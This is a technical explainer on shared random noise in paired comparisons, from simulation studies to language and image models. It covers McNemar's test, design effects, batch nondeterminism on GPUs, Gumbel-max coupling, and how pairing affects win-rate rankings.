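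Negative correlation is useful for estimating the average of a single system. A simulator can pair each run on U with a run on 1 − U, so that a lucky run tends to offset an unlucky one. This method is called antithetic variates. Haas (2020) warns in the lecture slides *Efficiency-Improvement Techniques* that combining it with common random numbers can backfire, because the first system's run on U becomes negatively correlated with the second system's run on 1 − U, which adds variance to the comparison.

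Common random numbers can also fail in ordinary models. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, ran experiments on a typical inventory model, in which a business decides how much stock to hold. Sharing random numbers made the results of different stock policies negatively correlated and increased the variance of the comparison.

Shared noise can also make a comparison less precise, as a made-up shop shows. Customers want either 50 or 150 items in a month, with equal probability, and each unsold item or missed sale costs £1. Stocking 50 items costs nothing in a quiet month and £100 in a busy one, and the reverse is true of stocking 150. Each policy costs £50 on average, with a variance of 2,500, so the difference between them has a variance of 5,000 if they are tested on independent months. If they are tested on the same months, stocking 150 always costs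 £100 more in a quiet month and £100 less in a busy one, so the variance of the difference is 10,000.

The previous section's edit that reversed which draws lead to harm is an extreme case of negative correlation. A small pilot run can reveal such a correlation. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* compares three designs that use either technique alone or both together, and finds that none is always best, even for very simple systems. It proposes pilot runs of both systems to estimate which design will give the smallest variance.

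### Analysing the pairs

When two arms share noise, the results within a pair are not independent, so the pair is the unit of analysis. The tester subtracts one result from the other in each pair, averages the differences and calculates the standard error from their spread. A formula for independent arms omits the covariance, so its confidence interval is too wide if the correlation is positive and too narrow if it is negative.

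For yes-or-no results, all the evidence about the direction of the effect comes from discordant pairs, those where the arms disagree. Suppose a team runs 250 pairs with these results:

| | Edited model harmless | Edited model harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model harmful | 18 | 107 |
| Unedited model harmless | 118 | 7 |

The edit prevented harm in 18 pairs and caused it in 7, so the harm rate fell by 11/250, or 4.4 percentage points. If the true average effect were zero, harm prevented and harm caused would be equally likely in each discordant pair. McNemar's test therefore gives a p-value of 4.3%, the probability that 25 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 7. The paired 95% interval runs from a fall of 8.3 points to a fall of 0.5. Ignoring the pairing and comparing harm rates of 50.0% and 45.6% would give a 95% interval from a fall of 13.1 points to a rise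 of 4.3.

McNemar's test therefore concerns the average effect, not whether the edit ever changes a result, which a single discordant pair can show.

Using the same prompts in both arms is another form of pairing, and it helps even when the noise in the two arms is independent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analysing differences item by item in such cases, because this removes variation in question difficulty. The randomness in the models' answers remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, after pairing by question, this randomness was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

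Comparing three or more arms takes more care because all the differences depend on the same draws. *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation* offers two procedures for finding the best of several systems. One uses the Bonferroni inequality to divide the permitted error rate among the comparisons, which is safe but conservative. The other is exact only if the arms depend on each other in a particular way. *Analyzing Simulation Experiments with Common Random Numbers* instead fits a regression that allows any pattern of covariances between runs.

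### Paired seeds in a simulated economy

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested paired analysis on a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns its tax policy by trial and error. The intervention let the government pay a universal basic income. For each of three government goals (raising GDP, reducing inequality, or both), Sharma trained the economy with and without this option on the same 22 seeds, making 44 runs per goal. Each seed fixed the starting conditions, the random events and the randomness in learning.

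The correlations between the arms ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for GDP and wealth inequality. These are the results for the combined goal, with inequality on the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality:

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Paired 95% interval | Interval ignoring the pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wealth inequality | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
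| GDP per person (hundred thousands) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |
| Tax as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

Pairing narrows the interval for wealth inequality by a factor of 4.6, which would take about 21 times as many runs without pairing. When the goal was GDP alone, the correlation for wealth inequality was only 0.68, so pairing narrowed the interval by a factor of 1.7, and the interval still included zero.

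Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few kinds of fiscal policy, largely determined by the seed, and that adding a basic income adjusts that policy only locally. The GDP results under the combined goal fit this, since the typical difference between two runs on the same seed was about 6% of the variation between seeds. For wealth inequality under the same goal, it was about 53%.

Both analyses give the same estimated effects by construction, so the table shows how much precision is lost by ignoring the pairing and does not compare two separate experiments. It covers only one simulator and one intervention. Some of the economic conclusions are weaker than the text implies. Sharma writes that income inequality also fell when reducing inequality was the only goal, but the reported change is a rise of 0.002, with a paired interval from −0.021 to 0.026.

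Sharma also says that pairing doesn't reduce precision when the correlation is zero. This is nearly true with 22 seeds. With three seeds, the paired interval would be about 55% wider than the independent one, because the paired analysis has only three differences from which to estimate their spread.

### A few seeds and many prompts

If a team runs every prompt on the same five seeds in both arms, it can't count each prompt and seed as an independent pair, because pairs that share a seed use the same random draws. In the three-token model from the first section, the edit to the score of "Sure" changes the first token on 9.5% of draws. If the team tests 1,000 prompts with similar token probabilities, there is a 61% chance that none of the five first draws falls in that 9.5%. The team would then see no change in the first token of any reply. With a fresh draw for each prompt, it would expect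 about 95 changes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, give a formula for the loss of information. If m runs share each seed and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This factor is the design effect. With 100 prompts on each of five seeds and a correlation of only 0.1 between differences that share a seed, the design effect is 10.9, so the 500 pairs give about as much precision as 46 independent pairs. Adding prompts without adding seeds could not raise that equivalent number above 50.

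Chen and colleagues measured design effects for AI agents that answer questions from a store of notes and add their answers to it. They ran five models on each seed, which also determined the topic and the false claim planted in the store. For the average outcome, the design effect was 3.75, so five runs on one seed gave as much information as 1.33 independent runs. For differences between two treatments on the same seed, it was only 1.14 to 1.47, because subtraction removed most of the variation that the runs shared. The dependence between runs on the same seed was hard to notice in small samples. With three seeds, the seed seemed to explain 2.0% of the variance, but with nine it explained 68.8%.

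The simplest remedy is to give each prompt its own fresh seed and share it only between the two arms. If that is impractical, the tester can average the differences over all prompts for each seed and treat these averages as the data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies language models trained with random rewards, does this with training seeds and notes that its 200 test questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds". It uses a test that reverses the signs of the seed-level differences in every possible combination. Five seeds give only 32 combinations, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, even if all five differences have the same sign.

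Which seeds count as the unit also depends on the claim. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent to find a ball in a small grid world, using the same 30 training seeds for both, and tested them on 64 maps. For a fixed set of maps, the variance of the estimated gap between the two kinds of agent is

A / seeds + B / (seeds × maps) + C / (seeds × maps × repeats)

A is the variance between training seeds, B is how much the gap on particular maps varies from seed to seed, and C is the variance from random choices during testing. Adding more maps or repeats does not reduce A. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that detecting a 10-point gap in success rates would take 11 paired seeds and detecting a 5-point gap would take 43. Testing each agent three times instead of once would only reduce the number of seeds needed for a 5-point gap from 43 to 36.

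A team that edits one trained model and makes claims only about that model can count each new draw of sampling noise as a separate observation. To claim that a training method makes models safer, the team needs several training runs with each method, because thousands of replies from one trained model are still evidence from a single run.

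## Why the same seed does not always give the same noise

Using the same seed in both arms fixes the order of the random numbers, but not what each number is used for. The arms are synchronised only if each draw serves the same purpose in both. Even then, rounding errors can make two runs of the same model differ.

### An extra draw

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes a simulation of two people who may catch a disease on the same day, independently of each other. The program draws a random number for person 1, who becomes infected if the number is below their risk. It draws a second number, for the incubation time, only if person 1 is infected, and then moves on to person 2.

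Suppose the program uses the toy generator from the first section with seed 7, so the draws are 0.375, 0.0625 and 0.5. Person 1's risk is 0.4, or 0.2 with a vaccine, and person 2's risk is 0.3.

| Draw | Person 1 unvaccinated | Person 1 vaccinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.375 | Person 1 is infected | Person 1 stays healthy |
| 0.0625 | Sets person 1's incubation time | Person 2 is infected |
| 0.5 | Person 2 stays healthy | Not used |

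Vaccinating person 1 seems to have infected person 2. In a larger population, everyone after person 2 would also get the wrong draw until another difference happened to cancel the shift. Even a placebo has this effect if the program makes an extra draw, like the discarded one in the second section, to check whether the vaccine works.

Each arm taken alone is still a correct simulation, as Buffalo and colleagues stress, so averaging over many seeds still gives the right average effect. But the comparison for person 2 fails because the two runs gave that person different random draws.

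Two runs can have similar totals even when their draws are misaligned. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 30% risk of infection and use one draw each. Shifting every draw to the next person changes the total number of infections by at most one, but it changes the result for about 420 people. When a simulation mixes many kinds of decision, the totals from the two runs tend to lose their correlation as well. Buffalo and colleagues warn that the correlation can turn negative, in which case sharing a seed makes the comparison less precise.

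### Matching draws to decisions

The traditional remedy is to give each kind of event its own stream of random numbers. Cornejo, Mayorga and Hassmiller Lich mention two disease models that used separate streams for different life events. With separate streams, an extra draw for a vaccination doesn't change the random numbers used for births or deaths. But one extra birth still shifts the draws for all later births.

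*Noise free comparisons* (Klein, 2024) illustrates full matching with five simulated people, called agents. Each agent has a vaccination draw and an infection draw, both whole numbers from 0 to 9. An agent gets the vaccine if its vaccination draw is below 5. It catches the disease if its infection draw is below 5, or below 4 if it is vaccinated.

| Agent | Vaccination draw | Infection draw | Without the programme | With the programme |
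| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 (vaccinated) | 8 | Healthy | Healthy |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | Infected | Infected |
| 3 | 1 (vaccinated) | 7 | Healthy | Healthy |
| 4 | 3 (vaccinated) | 4 | Infected | Healthy |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | Infected | Infected |

The programme protects agent 4 and changes nothing for anyone else. If both decisions came from one stream, vaccination would use 8, 4, 7, 4 and 2, leaving 2, 8, 1, 3 and 7 for infection. Agents 1, 3 and 4 would then catch the disease, and the number of cases would stay at three. Two of those three would be unvaccinated agents who were healthy without the programme.

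Starsim, a disease-simulation framework that Klein and colleagues described in 2024, applies this matching to whole populations. Every decision has its own stream, and each stream jumps to a fixed position at the start of a time step, so using fewer draws in one step does not change the draws in the next. Each agent has a slot, its place in the list of draws for a decision. A newborn gets its slot from a draw that belongs to its mother, so extra births elsewhere do not change it. When two agents meet, Starsim combines a draw from each into a number for that pair, which does not depend on who else is meeting. Klein and colleagues tried the method on three quite different applications, including the programme against bleeding after childbirth from the previous section. It reduced the number of runs needed for a given standard error, in some cases more than tenfold.

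Births are hard to handle because the program has to match the same person across both arms. *Common Random Numbers*, from the documentation of Vivarium, another simulation framework, gives the example of John Smith, the 500th person in the baseline run, who is born two years after it starts. If the intervention doubles fertility, the 500th person is born after one year and is somebody else. Vivarium therefore identifies people by characteristics that the modeller chooses, such as age, sex and time of entry.

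Buffalo and colleagues propose replacing the running list of numbers with a generator that computes each draw directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2". If person 1 never falls ill, the program skips person 1's incubation draw, and person 2's draw stays the same. Two suitable generators are Philox, which is about half as fast as a common conventional generator, and Threefry, which is slightly faster than the conventional one, though working out the labels adds some time.

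The modeller still has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. Suppose a patient sees one nurse in the baseline run and a different nurse in the intervention run, because the first is off sick. If the modeller labels the event by appointment, both runs use the same draw to determine whether the patient catches the disease. Labelling it by patient and nurse gives the two runs different draws, and Buffalo and colleagues say that no valid individual counterfactual exists for that encounter. The choice matters only for claims about individuals, since the average effect is the same with either label.

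Modellers often match draws so that they can make those individual claims. In *Keeping the noise down*, Stout and Goldie (2008) used synchronised random numbers in a breast cancer simulation, so that identical women appeared in every run and the modellers could calculate statistics for individuals directly. If screening adds a month to the average woman's life, independent runs can estimate that average. Matched runs can also show whether every woman gains a month or one in a hundred gains more than eight years, because they follow each simulated woman with and without screening. These results describe the simulated women, and they apply to real patients only as far as the model's assumptions about chance do.

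### When the draws match and the arithmetic does not

Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real formats keep more digits, but order still matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes adding the same eight numbers in random orders and getting 102 different totals.

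A graphics chip (GPU) speeds up a long sum by splitting it among its cores and combining their subtotals. The small program that does this, called a kernel, splits the sum in a way that keeps the cores busy. The best split can depend on the type of chip and on the batch, the group of requests the chip is processing together. So a user's result may depend on how many other people are using the server.

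Thinking Machines Lab argues that outputs vary because the server's load, and with it the batch size, keeps changing. It disagrees with the common explanation that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, and it notes that the kernels language models use to produce text generally have this property. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same replies.

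To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which involves no random draws. It got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

A rounding error can change which token is chosen at temperature zero when two tokens have almost equal scores, and in sampling when a draw lands very close to a boundary between tokens. In the three-token model, "Sure" begins at 0.910. If rounding moves that boundary by 0.0001, one draw in 10,000 gives a different token. With a similar shift at every step, a 1,000-token reply has about a 10% chance of at least one changed token, and everything after that token may change too.

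### The same seed in six image models

For *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six recent text-to-image models in November 2026. Four were diffusion models, and two produced images token by token, much as a language model writes text. The researchers made each image alone and again in a batch, usually of eight, with the same prompt and noise. They also repeated runs without changing anything, and every repeat matched the original pixel for pixel.

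The batched images usually did not match the ones made alone. The table gives the average structural similarity between the two versions, which is 1 for identical images, for the runs with sets of 100 prompts. Each column is a number format, with 16 bits for bf16 and eight for int8 and fp8.

| Model | Type | bf16 | int8 | fp8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiDream-O1 | Diffusion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.686 |
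| FLUX 3 Klein | Diffusion | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.893 |
| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.876 | – | – |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Diffusion | 0.875 | – | 0.863 |
| Emu3.5 | Token by token | 0.598 | 0.597 | – |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Token by token | 0.40–0.44 | – | – |

Only HiDream-O1 ever produced batched images identical to the single ones, and only in bf16 and int8. FLUX 3 Klein's differences in those two formats were too small to see. The abstract's figures for Janus-Pro, 0.261 and 0.229, are more extreme but come from only ten prompts. Its range for SDXL in bf16, 0.96 to 0.98, is well above the average of 0.876 over 2,504 batched images.

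Conde and colleagues chose many prompts that asked for checkerboards, gratings and other fine patterns because small numerical changes are most likely to show there, so ordinary pictures may change less. Most batched images were as good as the single ones. Prompts with digits were an exception. For example, one Qwen-Image scoreboard had correct digits when generated alone and corrupted digits when generated in a batch.

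Resistance to batching did not guarantee the same images on different hardware. FLUX 3 Klein's single images in bf16 had an average similarity of only 0.699 between two types of NVIDIA card. HiDream-O1 scored 0.913 in a separate test with newer source code, and no image was identical on both cards.

If a researcher made the unedited Janus-Pro images in batches and the edited ones one at a time, the pairs would have a similarity of about 0.4 even with an edit that did nothing. Because the pairs share a seed, the difference would look like an effect of the edit. Running both sets on the same card with the same batch size removes this problem. Whether the images are batched at all matters more than the exact batch size, since going from one image to eight changed the results far more than going from eight to 32.

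In three of the models, Conde and colleagues traced the first divergence in the calculations to a normalisation step in Janus-Pro, a convolution in SDXL and a scaling factor shared by the whole batch in the fp8 version of Qwen-Image. Correcting a single step never made a whole model independent of batch size. They hypothesise that token-by-token models are affected most because one changed token alters the context for all later ones, while a diffusion model updates the whole image at every step and may average small errors out.

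### Repeatable language models and seeds in commercial services

One fix for language models is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's replies about Feynman were identical. However, the kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds on the ordinary server, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version, compared with the 61.5% implied by the times for Thinking Machines Lab's improved version.

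The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang both offer this option, but neither uses it by default. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature was still in beta in late November 2026, and dozens of models had passed vLLM's tests, but others might not work. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first version of the feature on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines, though they did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used.

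SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how to combine the option with sampling. Each request can carry its own seed, so its draws do not depend on what else the server is doing. If the user does not supply a seed, the deterministic mode uses 42 for every request. A tester who forgets this will run all the prompts on the same seed, causing the loss of information described in the previous section. Asking the same question 100 times will then produce 100 identical replies.

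Commercial services give testers less control. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says outputs will be "mostly deterministic" if users set a seed and keep everything else the same. Each response includes a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI updates its system. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's service, says responses often vary somewhat even when the seed and fingerprint match.

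Some interfaces don't accept a seed. In 2025, a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)* said that the seed worked only through the older Chat Completions interface, and users who had moved to the newer Responses interface were asking for it back. Google's Gemini models accepted a seed through Google's own software kit but not through OpenAI's library, according to a reply to Ngyn_An's question in *Consistent Output Gemini, optimize parametter for reproducible*. These forum posts are more than a year old, so a tester should check the current documentation. Even with a seed, the customer can't set the batch size or choose the chip, so two replies from the same seed are not a true fixed-noise pair, and independent comparisons are safer.

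### Replays and placebos

A tester can check whether a set-up holds the noise fixed by running the unedited model twice on the same seeds. Each output should be identical in both runs. If 3% of the replies change, about 3% could also change when comparing the unedited and edited models, even if the edit has no effect.

The replay has to run under the same conditions as the real comparison. Conde and colleagues' replays matched perfectly because the batch stayed the same, so they would not have revealed any differences caused by running one arm in batches and the other alone. On a shared server, the tester should spread the replays over busy and quiet periods. A small replay test is also weak evidence. If none of 100 replies changes, the true rate of changed replies could still be almost 3%.

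The next check is to run the code for the intervention with its strength set to zero. For a vaccine simulation, this is the placebo that Buffalo and colleagues describe, where any change in who gets infected reveals misaligned draws. They add that a clean result does not prove that the draws are aligned, since a real vaccine prevents infections and so skips draws that the placebo leaves in place. For a neural network, the tester can add zero to the activations that the real edit would change. The output should not change, but the extra code may cause the software to use different kernels, which the test would detect.

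Even if both checks pass, a change in the output may be weak evidence about the content of an edit, because almost any disturbance to a network will change the chosen token on some draws. In the three-token model, lowering the score of "Sure" by 1 changed the first token on 9.5% of draws. Lowering the score of "That" by 1 changed it on 13.8%, although this edit made "Sure" slightly more likely. A team that counted changed replies would rank the wrong edit as stronger.

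The team therefore needs a placebo of about the same numerical size as the real edit. If the edit adds a particular list of numbers to the network's activations, the placebo can add a random list of the same length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). One random list might happen to affect refusals, so it is better to try several. The team then runs the real edit and the placebos on the same seeds and counts how many harmful replies each one prevents and causes. If the real edit prevents 18 and causes 7, and typical placebos produce similar numbers, the edit has changed those 25 outcomes, but the team has no evidence that it did so by doing what it was designed to do.

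## Shared noise in comparisons of language models

How often two language models produce the same token from shared noise depends on the sampler. In the three-token example, lowering the score of "Sure" changed the token on 9.5% of draws with the line method and 5.5% with the Gumbel-max sampler. Even rare changes accumulate over a long reply.

### The Gumbel-max sampler

The sampler works like a race between tokens. At each step, it draws a separate uniform number u for every token in the vocabulary and gives the token a finishing time:

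finishing time = −ln(u) / the token's probability

The token with the shortest time wins, and the program adds it to the text. The values of −ln(u) follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so a token with probability 0.7 has an average time of 1.43 and a token with probability 0.1 has an average time of 10. When exponential times compete, each one is the shortest with a probability proportional to its rate, which is 1 divided by its average. Here the rates are the tokens' own probabilities, which add up to 1, so each token wins exactly as often as it should. (The name comes from an equivalent recipe that adds −ln(−ln(u)), which follows a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each probability and picks the largest total.)

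Two models share noise by using the same u for the same token at the same step. Suppose the unedited model gives "Sorry", "That" and "Sure" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an edit changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Token | Draw u | −ln(u) | Time, unedited | Time, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorry | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| That | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Sure | 0.6 | 0.51 | 5.11 | 2.55 |

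On these draws the unedited model gives "Sorry" and the edited model gives "That". No shared draws could give the reverse, because the edit slows "Sorry" down and speeds "That" up. In general, if a token wins in one arm, a different token can win in the other arm only if its probability has risen by a larger factor than the first token's, or fallen by a smaller one. This property is called counterfactual stability, and the line method lacks it.

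According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a popular software library for neural networks, works in this way. Running both models from the same seed is then enough to share the noise, if the models have the same vocabulary and the arithmetic problems described in the previous section are under control. One could compare models with different vocabularies by converting them to predict single characters, but this would require approximations.

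Each random draw belongs to a token, so using one seed for a whole multiple-choice test can push the answers towards the same letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes this effect in a test where every question in a pass had the same noise. The shares of A, B, C and D varied between passes 11.8 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.03 times for independent draws. The number of correct answers did not vary more than expected, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

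### The most that two arms can agree

A coupling is any way of generating two arms' outputs together that leaves each arm's distribution unchanged. A maximal coupling makes the outputs match as often as possible. In the example, both arms can give "Sorry" on at most 0.5 of draws, because the edited model gives it only that often. They can both give "That" on at most 0.2 of draws and "Sure" on at most 0.1. The outputs can therefore match on at most 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.80 of draws, which is 1 minus the total variation distance.

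Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, set out the standard procedure for reaching this limit:

1. Draw a token from the unedited model.
2. Let the edited arm keep the token with a probability equal to its edited probability divided by its unedited one, or always if that ratio is above 1. Here the edited arm keeps "Sorry" five times in seven and always keeps the other two.
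3. If the edited arm rejects the token, draw a new one for it from the tokens whose probability rose, in proportion to the rise. Here "That" and "Sure" are equally likely.

The edited arm then gives "Sorry" with probability 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The rejected 0.2 is split evenly between "That" and "Sure", which raises "That" to 0.3 and "Sure" to 0.2, as required.

The agreement under shared Gumbel noise takes slightly more work. Write e for each token's value of −ln(u). "That" beats "Sorry" in the unedited arm if the e for "Sorry" is more than 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times the e for "That". In the edited arm it has to be more than 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times as large, so "That" beats "Sorry" in both arms if it is more than 3.5 times as large. The same reasoning for "Sure" gives ratios of 0.5 and 0.67, of which the larger is 0.67. An exponential variable with an average of 1 exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and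 averaging over the possible values for "That" gives

P(both arms give "That") = 1 / (1 + 3.5 + 0.67) = 0.194

For "Sorry" the result is 1 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5, and for "Sure" it is 1 / (1 + 7 + 2) = 0.1. The total is 0.794. The missing 0.006 comes from draws that give "That" in the unedited arm and "Sure" in the edited arm. These draws occur because the edit doubled the probability of "Sure" but raised the probability of "That" by only half.

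| Method | Both arms give the same token |
| --- | --- |
| Independent draws | 0.43 |
| Shared draw, line method | 0.70 |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 0.794 |
| Maximal coupling | 0.80 |

Maximal coupling needs both models' probabilities when a token is drawn. With shared Gumbel noise, the arms can run separately, even months apart, as long as they use the same noise draws. They may then pick the same token slightly less often than under maximal coupling. Daliri and colleagues prove that if the total variation distance is D, shared Gumbel noise gives the same token with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), and that no method in which the arms share only random numbers can guarantee more. On real next-token distributions, they found that the rate of agreement was often close to that of maximal coupling.

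The line method has no such guarantee. Suppose one arm picks evenly among tokens 1 to 100 and the other picks evenly among tokens 2 to 101. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but every shared token shifts by one place on the line, so the arms never pick the same token. With shared Gumbel noise, they pick the same token on 98% of draws.

Daliri and colleagues studied speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small model draft tokens for it to accept or replace. The usual method applies a maximal coupling to the two models' tokens. Updating the small model can then change the large model's text even if the large model's seed, weights and output distribution stay the same. A tester comparing two arms on a server that uses this method therefore has to keep the small model fixed too. With shared Gumbel noise, the choice of small model does not affect the text.

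### Agreement over a long reply

Suppose two models agree on 99% of tokens when given the same preceding text. The probability that their replies are identical after 100 tokens is 0.99^100, or about 37%. About half of the pairs differ by token 69, and fewer than 1% are identical after 500 tokens. With 99.9% agreement per token, about 37% of replies are identical after 1,000 tokens. Real models' agreement rate varies, because the preceding text nearly determines some tokens and leaves many options for others, but the effect is similar.

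After the first difference, the two models are continuing different texts. The draw for token 57 may decide a verb in one reply and a comma in the other, so the replies are no longer synchronised even though their random numbers still match. They may stay in step for a while if the difference was a synonym of the same length. But if one reply has an extra token, everything after it uses the wrong draws, like the simulated people in the previous section who got their neighbours' random numbers.

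The comparison stays unbiased, but it may lose precision. The loss depends on how early in the reply the result is determined. If the first few tokens determine whether a model refuses, refusals should stay correlated between the arms however much the later wording differs. Shared noise should help much less when the result depends on the end of a long chain of reasoning.

### How many samples shared noise saves

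Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this design coupled generation. It requires fewer samples whenever two models tend to be right on the same draws, which follows from the variance identity in the section on common random numbers. They prove that two models have this tendency in two simple cases.

In the first case, every prompt has just two possible answers of one token each, such as true and false. With a counterfactually stable sampler, whenever the model less likely to be right answers correctly, the other model does too. If the two models are right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the variance of the difference drops from 0.45 to 0.09, so one-fifth as many samples give the same precision. The researchers acknowledge that this case has limited practical value, because an evaluator who can see the two probabilities can calculate the difference without sampling. In the second case, the answer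 may be any single token and the sampler is Gumbel-max. The variance then falls if the two models are similar enough, but the theorem doesn't quantify how similar they must be.

The experiments used small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer bits. One experiment compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the college computer science questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Estimating the difference in accuracy to within about 0.034 took 40% fewer samples with shared noise. For the most similar models, the reduction reached 75%.

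For many pairs, the saving was much smaller. Among the 28 possible pairs of eight Qwen models, shared noise cut the number of samples by at least 10% for about 40% of pairs on the same MMLU questions. The figure was 61% on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and 32% on HumanEval, which contains programming tasks. When two models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated, and shared noise was no better than independent draws.

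Conditions on MMLU and GSM8K were also favourable to shared noise, because the instructions asked for a single letter or number, which left little room for the replies to diverge. HumanEval requires a whole program, and fewer Qwen pairs benefited there. This is consistent with agreement falling as text gets longer, although the tasks also differ in other ways. Qwen3-8B can reason at length before it answers, but the researchers switched that mode off, so the benefit they measured is weak evidence about models that write thousands of tokens before answering.

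### A ranking that depends on the pairing

Sharing noise does not change the average difference between two models' scores, but it can change the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which one model's reply beats the other's. Suppose two models give the better of two possible answers with probabilities p and p′, where p′ is larger. With independent draws, the stronger model wins with probability p′(1 − p) and the weaker one with probability p(1 − p′). With shared noise and a counterfactually stable sampler, the stronger model wins with probability p′ − p and the weaker one never wins.

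Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common prompts in which the choice of design changes the ranking. The table adds each model's mean accuracy and loss rate to the paper's figures. The win and loss rates are averages over each model's two opponents.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on the first prompt | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
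| Right on the second prompt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Win rate, independent draws | 0.1545 | 0.1568 | 0.1623 |
| Loss rate, independent draws | 0.1470 | 0.1643 | 0.1623 |
| Win rate, shared noise | 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |
| Loss rate, shared noise | 0.0450 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| Wins minus losses, either design | +0.0075 | −0.0075 | 0 |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last by wins with independent draws, but model 1 ranks first with shared noise. Both rankings use exact win probabilities, so more data would not make them agree.

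A model's margin, its win rate minus its loss rate, is the same in both designs. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, one model's score minus the other's is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The average of this difference is the gap in accuracy, which does not depend on how the replies are paired. Model 1's margin is 0.0075 in both designs because its accuracy is that far above the average of its two opponents' accuracies.

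Win rates differ because they also depend on ties:

win rate = (1 − share of ties + wins minus losses) / 2

With independent draws, model 1 ties in 69.9% of its comparisons and model 3 in 67.6%. Because model 3 ties less often, it has both more wins and more losses. Counting each tie as half a win corrects for this and ranks the models by accuracy under either design.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues go further and suggest that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may be "confounded by the randomness inherent to the generation process". However, as the second section explained, confounding requires a systematic link between the noise and the model, and independent draws have no such link. A disagreement caused by confounding would also survive infinite data, so the fact that this one does cannot show whether confounding is present.

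The two designs estimate different quantities. The independent win rate is the probability that a fresh reply from one model beats a fresh reply from another, as when someone sees two chatbots answer side by side. The shared-noise win rate is the share of draws on which changing the model changes the winner, and it depends on the sampler as well as the models. Its advantage is that a model never beats an identical copy of itself, whereas with independent draws a model that is right half the time beats its copy in a quarter of comparisons.

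In the three-model example, the shared-noise ranking matches the order of accuracy, but in other cases only the independent ranking does. Suppose model A is right with probability 0.6 on both prompts, model B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and model C with probability 0.5 on both. Their accuracies are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Independent win rates rank them in that order, at 0.285, 0.248 and 0.213. With shared noise, B comes first with 0.175, ahead of A with 0.150.

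Subtracting losses from wins fully solves the problem only when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose two models each score 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If the pairing matches the first model's scores of 1, 2 and 3 with the second's scores of 2, 3 and 1, respectively, the second model wins two comparisons out of three, even though the score distributions are identical. Comparing average scores avoids this.

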